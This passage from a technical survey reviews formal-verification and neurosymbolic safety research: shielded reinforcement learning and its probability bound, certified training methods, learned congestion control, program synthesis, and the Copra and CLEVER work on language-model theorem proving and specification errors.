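Some outside evidence supports looking several steps ahead. Kushwaha (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar shield on a learned linear model, but with one-step conditions. On walking tasks from the same benchmark collection, the shield reduced violations only in some settings, and Kushwaha suggests multi-step conditions as a remedy.

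### What the probability bound is worth

RAMPS also comes with a theorem. If the solver finds a safe plan at each of *K* steps, the system stays safe throughout with probability

$$P\ \ge\ 1-K\delta,\qquad \delta=1-q+\frac{1}{(2N)^{1/3}}+\frac{1}{4\cdot 2^{1/3}N^{2/3}},$$

where *N* is the number of held-out errors and *q* the fraction of them that ε covers. Ambadkar and colleagues don't work out what this amounts to in practice, but the arithmetic is easy. Take *q* = 0.99, as in their experiments, and suppose *N* is 10,000. Then δ is about 0.047. The bound is 53% after ten steps, and from 22 steps on it is below zero, which is no information at all. More data helps only a little. Even with unlimited data δ is still 0.01, and the bound is empty from 100 steps on.

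Raising *q* doesn't solve this problem. Guaranteeing 90% safety over 1,000 steps would require δ to be at most 0.0001, and the cube-root term alone would then require more than 500 billion held-out errors. A higher *q* also means a larger ε and a more conservative shield. The theorem assumes that the errors are independent samples from one distribution, but a policy that is still learning keeps moving into states that earlier versions seldom visited.

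RAMPS may still be safe, because the bound treats every error above ε as a violation, while most such errors will happen well away from the limit or push the system in a harmless direction. But the case for RAMPS on runs of any length rests on the experiments, and the theorem adds very little.

The theorem's other condition is that the solver finds a plan at every step. Ambadkar and colleagues reply that this cannot be guaranteed in advance for learned models, that earlier work makes the same assumption, and that the problem was solvable in over 98% of steps in their experiments. The backup policy was never needed on the pendulum or SafeHumanoid. This is a reasonable answer about solvability, but it does not address the size of *K*δ, and a failure rate of just under 2% could still leave nearly 20 steps unprotected in a run of 1,000.

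Ambadkar said in AIhub's *Extending the reward structure in reinforcement learning* (2026) that he wants to try RAMPS on real robots and extend it to vision, where the state consists of pixels and nobody can write the specification as limits on state variables. He also hopes to bring his work to language models, perhaps by adding neurosymbolic elements to them, and to contribute to better alignment algorithms. These plans have no results yet. The difficulty he describes for pixels seems at least as serious for text, since it's unclear what the limit on θ would correspond to in a paragraph of bad advice.

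### Certificates as a training signal

Chenxi Yang worked on changing a network during training until a proof about it succeeds, rather than correcting its actions with a shield. A verifier's usual yes-or-no result is of little use for this because it doesn't show whether the network is getting closer to passing. Her three systems all turn the attempted proof into a number that training can improve.

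**DSE.** Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, deal with networks inside ordinary code. This is their example, with the specification that *z* must end up at most 1 for every *x* in [−5, 5]:

```
y = network(x)
if y <= 1
then z = x + 10
else z = x - 5
```

Suppose the network's outputs lie in [−2, 2]. The "then" branch puts *z* in [5, 15], which is always unsafe, and the "else" branch puts it in [−10, 0], which is always safe. A small change to the network's weights has no effect on *z* within either branch, so there is no gradient to follow. DSE gives each path a probability equal to the share of the interval that takes it, here 3/4 for "then" and 1/4 for "else". It samples paths and follows the gradient

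$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[U]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla U]+\mathbb{E}[U\,\nabla\log p],$$

where *U* measures how unsafe a path is and *p* is its probability. The $\nabla U$ term makes a path safer, and the $\nabla\log p$ term makes unsafe paths less likely. In the example only the latter helps. It pushes the network's outputs upward until they all exceed 1 and the program can no longer take the unsafe path.

On four control and navigation problems, DSE made about 80% of the program's paths provably safe with only 200 training examples. An extended version of DIFFAI, the leading earlier method, failed to produce safe programs on three of the four. One of these was a track with two cars, where the training data came from a path planner that avoided walls but ignored the other car. More data of that kind could not have taught the cars to avoid each other, but the specification could. A low training loss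 does not prove that a program is safe, because sampling can miss a rare path. Yang and Chaudhuri therefore analyze the finished program separately, with a method that covers every path.

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a system that trains agents to cope with disturbed sensor readings. CAROL learns a model of the environment and uses abstract interpretation to carry intervals through several steps of the agent's network and the model together, which gives a lower bound on the total reward.

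In their small example the state starts at 1, the agent's action equals the state it observes, the action is added to the state, and each step's reward is state plus action. Leaving out random noise, two steps earn 2 + 4 = 6. Now let an adversary shift each observation by up to 0.5:

| | State | Observed state and action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1 | [0.5, 1.5] | [1.5, 2.5] |
| Step 2 | [1.5, 2.5] | [1, 3] | [2.5, 5.5] |

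The total lies in [4, 8], so no adversary of this strength can push it below 4. Training penalizes the gap between 6 and 4 if it exceeds the designer's limit.

On four simulated robots, CAROL's certified bounds were higher than those of two earlier methods for robust training. But the intervals widen with every step, and the certificates became weak at 10 steps for the Ant robot and 20 for HalfCheetah. The certificates also cover disturbances of only 1/255, less than a tenth of the size used in training. The agents performed well under simulated attacks of the full training size, but the certificates don't cover these. Like RAMPS's theorem, CAROL's holds only with high probability, because the model is learned.

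**Canopy.** Yang then applied the idea to internet congestion control with Divyanshu Saxena, Aditya Akella and others. A sender has to choose its congestion window, which is the amount of data it has in transit at once. A window that is too small wastes capacity, and one that is too large causes queues to build up. Orca, an existing learned controller, multiplies the window computed by the standard TCP Cubic algorithm by a factor between 1/4 and 4. *C3* (2024), the preprint of the Canopy paper, shows that 5% noise in the measured delay can make Orca leave much of a link unused.

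One of their specifications is the common-sense rule that the controller must not enlarge the window when delays have been long for several steps, or shrink it when they have been short. At each training step, the verifier computes the range of changes the network could make to the window across all delays in the stated interval. The score is the fraction of that range that the rule allows. If delays are long and the change could be anywhere from −6 to +2, the score is 6/8, or 0.75. In the best version, this score makes up a quarter of the reward, and Orca's original reward makes up the rest.

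After training, the verifier could fully certify the required behavior at 50–66% of time steps for long delays and 62–71% for short ones, roughly two to six times as often as for Orca. The controller is more reliable but still not verified, since 29–50% of steps lack a full certificate. In practice it also kept queues shorter, with 95th-percentile delay 29–78% lower than Orca's on links with large buffers.

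Yang and colleagues ran these tests on emulated links rather than live internet traffic, using 18 synthetic patterns of changing bandwidth and four recorded from real networks, including commercial mobile networks. The final version, *Canopy*, appeared at the EuroSys conference in April 2026, according to LDOS's *Publications and Related Works*. Its abstract mentions no deployment.

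## Programs and proofs written by language models

A proof about a robot is only as good as the description of how the robot moves, whereas a proof about a sorting function can rely on the programming language's exact definition of what each line does. Code therefore suits the approach of the earlier sections, in which a neural network proposes something and a symbolic tool checks it. Chaudhuri's group was already generating code in 2017, alongside its work on control, and turned to formal proofs once large language models could propose plausible steps. Chaudhuri argues that the ability to write code and solve mathematical problems can lead to AI that is "trustworthy, reliable, secure and highly capable". A proof still needs a specification, though, and the hard part is getting the specification right.

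### Code that satisfies a compiler

*Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation* (Murali, Qi and colleagues, 2017) presents Bayou, a system that writes the body of a Java method from a few hints, such as the names of library functions it should call. A neural network first predicts a sketch of the method, whereas in NDPS, which Murali also co-wrote, a designer supplied the sketch. The sketch contains the loops, branches and library calls, with the type of each argument, but no variable names. A random search then fills in the rest so that every variable has the right type. Given only the hint "readLine", Bayou produced a method that opens a file, reads it line by line, closes it and handles the error if the file is missing.

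On 10,000 test methods from Android apps, Bayou's ten best suggestions included the expected program 59% of the time, compared with 13% for the same kind of network trained directly on code. The hints in this test came from the expected program itself. With only a quarter of them, the figures fell to 21% and 2%. Bayou guarantees type safety, which means, for example, that the program never passes a number where a function expects a file. This falls far short of a safety guarantee, because a type-safe program can still delete the wrong file.

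Murali's work on misused software interfaces is closer to safety. Programmers seldom write formal specifications, so Murali, Chaudhuri and Jermaine (2017), in *Finding Likely Errors with Bayesian Specifications*, tried to learn normal usage from 500 Android apps. Their tool, Salento, takes a new program *F*, predicts which sequences of calls similar programs would make, and computes how far *F* departs from them:

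$$\sum_{\theta}P_F(\theta)\,\ln\frac{P_F(\theta)}{P(\theta)}.$$

Here θ is a sequence of calls, $P_F(\theta)$ is its probability in *F*, and $P(\theta)$ is its probability in similar programs. If similar programs put content in a dialog box 99% of the time, a program that always does so scores 0.01, while one that leaves the box empty a third of the time scores 0.91.

Murali and his co-authors inspected the top-scoring 10% of test programs and found ten kinds of possible bug. Most cases involved odd dialog boxes, but six apps set up encryption without choosing a mode and so got an insecure default. At the threshold that caught all the bugs they had found, about 75% of the warnings were justified, although only one author decided what counted as a bug. Salento flags unusual code, so it would miss the insecure default if most apps used it.

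Wen was second author of *Neural Program Generation Modulo Static Analysis* (Mukherjee et al., 2021). The paper's model writes a Java method piece by piece while a static analyzer, a tool that works out facts about code without running it, tracks which variables exist and their types. The network receives these facts before every choice. Of the methods it wrote, 86% passed all the checks, compared with 65–68% for three larger language models trained further on the same data and 47% for OpenAI's Codex, which had no such training. For a version of the same network without the analyzer's facts, the figure was 13%.

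The comparison somewhat favors the new model, which handles only part of the Java language. The facts also guide the network but don't constrain its output, so about one method in seven still failed. The checks cover problems such as undeclared variables and mismatched types, many of which a compiler would catch anyway, so this research has more to do with capability than with safety.

Murali's later papers at Meta include *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), of which he is first author. It describes CodeCompose, a coding assistant that Meta extended to 16,000 developers. CodeCompose's suggestions made up 8% of the code its users typed. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), which he co-wrote, uses language models to predict which changes to Meta's code are risky.

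The resulting risk score now helps supervise AI-written code. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026), about 20 features at Meta use the score, and it helps determine which changes are eligible for automated review. By default, the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify, while the threshold for changes from bots and AI is the safest 20% or 50%, depending on where the change came from. In one example, the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Missing the other 40% may be acceptable for a website, but it falls far short of the guarantee a proof provides.

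### Copra: a language model proposes, a proof assistant checks

A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq) can check a proof that a sorting function sorts, a property that a type checker can't verify. But someone has to write the proof, using commands called tactics. Each tactic simplifies what remains to be proved, until nothing is left.

*An In-Context Learning Agent for Formal Theorem-Proving* (Thakur, Tsoukalas, Wen and colleagues, 2023) introduced Copra, which gets its proof tactics from GPT-4. One of the paper's examples is the theorem that if *x* is even, so is *x*².

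After assuming that *x* mod 2 = 0, GPT-4 proposes replacing *x* mod 2 with 0. Lean rejects this because the expression *x* mod 2 doesn't occur in the goal. Copra puts the error message into the next prompt and marks the tactic as one to avoid at this point in the proof. GPT-4 then tries a lemma that doesn't fit the goal, and Lean rejects that too. Its third idea is a rule that turns the goal into

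$$\bigl((x \bmod 2)\cdot(x \bmod 2)\bigr)\bmod 2=0.$$

The replacement that failed at the start now works, and the rest is simple arithmetic. Copra can retry the replacement because it records failures separately for each proof state. To avoid loops, it rejects tactics that leave the goal at least as hard as an earlier one. It backtracks if several proposals in a row fail.

As with REVEL's shield, the guarantee doesn't depend on the neural network. A bad proposal wastes time, but it can't make a sound proof assistant accept a false theorem.

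On miniF2F, a set of 244 mathematics problems, Copra proved 29% of the theorems when it could look up existing lemmas. GPT-4 proved 14% when it had to write each proof in one go, and 16% when it had as many attempts as Copra had queries. Feedback from Lean therefore helped much more than extra attempts. Thakur and his co-authors also tested theorems from CompCert, a C compiler with a formal proof of correctness. Copra proved 57 of 118, and GPT-4 alone proved 36. The sample deliberately included all 98 theorems that an earlier prover had proved, so the success rate on CompCert as a whole would probably be lower.

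Thakur, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) found in *ProofWala* that training a model on proofs from both Lean and Rocq significantly improved its performance on Lean's main mathematics library and in adapting to category theory, but gave no statistically significant gain elsewhere. The group's best-known test of mathematical reasoning, PutnamBench, consists of university-level competition problems written for proof assistants. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Vellum*, a page about a project to connect language models with several proof assistants, credits George Tsoukalas, another of Chaudhuri's students, with leading PutnamBench and Thakur with leading Copra.

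### A correct proof of the wrong program

Suppose someone asks for a sorting function and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and this is easy to prove because an empty list has nothing out of order. The proof assistant correctly accepts the proof. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same elements as the input.

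The obvious repairs can fail too. Here is what a bad program could still return for the input [3, 1, 1]:

| Specification | Wrong output it allows |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | [ ] |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, same length, same values present | [1, 3, 3] |
| Ascending order, each value as often as in the input | None |

Only the last specification forces the answer [1, 1, 3].

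*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in FVAPPS, an earlier collection of programming problems with formal specifications. One problem asks for the least money a candidate must spend to win every vote. The specification requires only that the answer be non-negative, stay within a certain upper bound, and equal zero in a few simple cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies it.

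### How CLEVER tests the specification

CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean, adapted from OpenAI's HumanEval. The model first reads an English description and writes its own specification ψ, without seeing a human-written specification ψ*. It must then prove that the two are equivalent:

$$\forall f:\ \bigl(\forall x\ \psi(f,x)\bigr)\Longleftrightarrow\bigl(\forall x\ \psi^{*}(f,x)\bigr).$$

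The specifications ψ and ψ* are equivalent if any program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other. If the model's specification ψ for sorting didn't require the output to keep the input's elements, a program that always returns the empty list would meet ψ but not ψ*, so the two could not be proved equivalent. In the second stage, the model writes a program and proves that it meets ψ*. The model must complete both stages to solve the problem.

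Thakur and his co-authors also phrased the human-written specifications so that a model can't copy a program out of them. For example, the specification for adding two integers, *x* and *y*, requires that the result minus *x* minus *y* be zero. Annotators spent an average of 25 minutes writing each specification and 15 minutes reviewing each one written by another annotator.

In the first tests, which allowed ten minutes per problem, no system solved more than one of the 161 problems, and that one was the addition problem. Claude 3.7 with Copra proved 14 programs correct but could prove only two of its specifications equivalent to the human-written ones.

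Those scores are now out of date. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) gave the problems to coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, with at least an hour for each proof. By CLEVER's own rule, the Claude agent solved 59. Much of the remaining gap came from the benchmark itself, as Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 human-written specifications. The CLEVER team accepted every finding.

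Some of the errors closely resemble the sorting example. One specification lets a program drop duplicates, and another fails to require that the output be a rearrangement of the input. A third, for a cipher, requires decryption where the description asks for encryption. More than half of the flawed specifications mistranslate the idea into Lean, for example by writing "*P* and *Q*" for "if *P* then *Q*". One was meant to say that *if* the divisor is positive, the result must be a certain remainder. Because it uses "and", it requires the divisor to be positive, which no program can make true when the input is zero.

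These problems were short, and people who knew Lean had written and reviewed the specifications. Half of the specifications were still wrong, which is strong evidence that the specification is now a bigger obstacle than the proof, at least for small functions.

A proof can often succeed even when the specification is wrong. Claude proved a program correct on 34 of the 81 problems with a faulty specification or supporting definition. Those programs may still have been right, since a specification that demands too little also accepts correct programs. Comparing specifications exposed far more of the faults. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, whose findings Sosso and colleagues did not use to compile the list of faults, together identified 77 of the 81. CLEVER's central idea therefore works, and it can catch mistakes by people as well as by models.

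The comparison has its own weaknesses. An English description can have several reasonable readings, and CLEVER accepts only one. In a problem about finding the root of a polynomial, the human specification allows an approximate answer, but the description never mentions approximation, so the models wrote specifications that required an exact root and failed. Any two impossible specifications also count as equivalent, because both sides of the formula are false for every program. Claude proved two such equivalences. The second stage still prevents a full success in these cases, because no program can meet an impossible specification.

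*VERINA* (2025), a similar benchmark, argues that CLEVER's reliance on a sound and complete reference specification limits its relevance to real projects. Sosso and colleagues also let Claude prove programs correct against specifications it had written. It succeeded on 151 (96%) of the 157 problems that had no defects in the parts a model can't edit. But Claude also judged whether its specifications matched the descriptions, and the researchers checked only for evident errors. The score is therefore a good measure of how well Claude writes proofs, but much weaker evidence that it proves what people want.

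### Verified code and safety

Most software has long gone without formal proofs because they take so much work to write. Thakur and colleagues note that seL4, an operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness, reportedly took more than 20 person-years to develop. Language models that write proofs could reduce that work, but someone still has to decide what to prove.

Some specifications are easier to get right than most of CLEVER's. A rule against memory errors, for example, means roughly the same thing for every program and doesn't depend on a description in English, but it covers much less. The sorting function that always returns the empty list would satisfy the rule, since it never accesses memory it shouldn't.

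Thakur's research is more directly relevant to safety than the other work on code described here. If AI writes more code than people can read, a proof lets them check part of the code's behavior without trusting the model that wrote it, though they still have to read the specification.

### Sehgal's work on science and interpretability

Sehgal has worked mainly on models whose parts people can inspect. Cosmos, from *Neurosymbolic Grounding for Compositional World Models* (2024), predicts how a scene will change by treating it as a combination of objects, and is meant to handle new combinations. LaSR, from *Symbolic Regression with a Learned Concept Library* (2024), searches for equations that fit data with help from a language model. A 2025 paper builds a library of visual concepts for recognizing images. Chaudhuri presents LaSR as a tool for science and Cosmos as a way to make learned representations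 more robust. Better world models could help methods such as RAMPS, whose guarantees depend on an accurate model, and an equation is easier to audit than a neural network. But none of these projects is designed to prove that a system meets a safety specification, so they count as safety research only in a broad sense.
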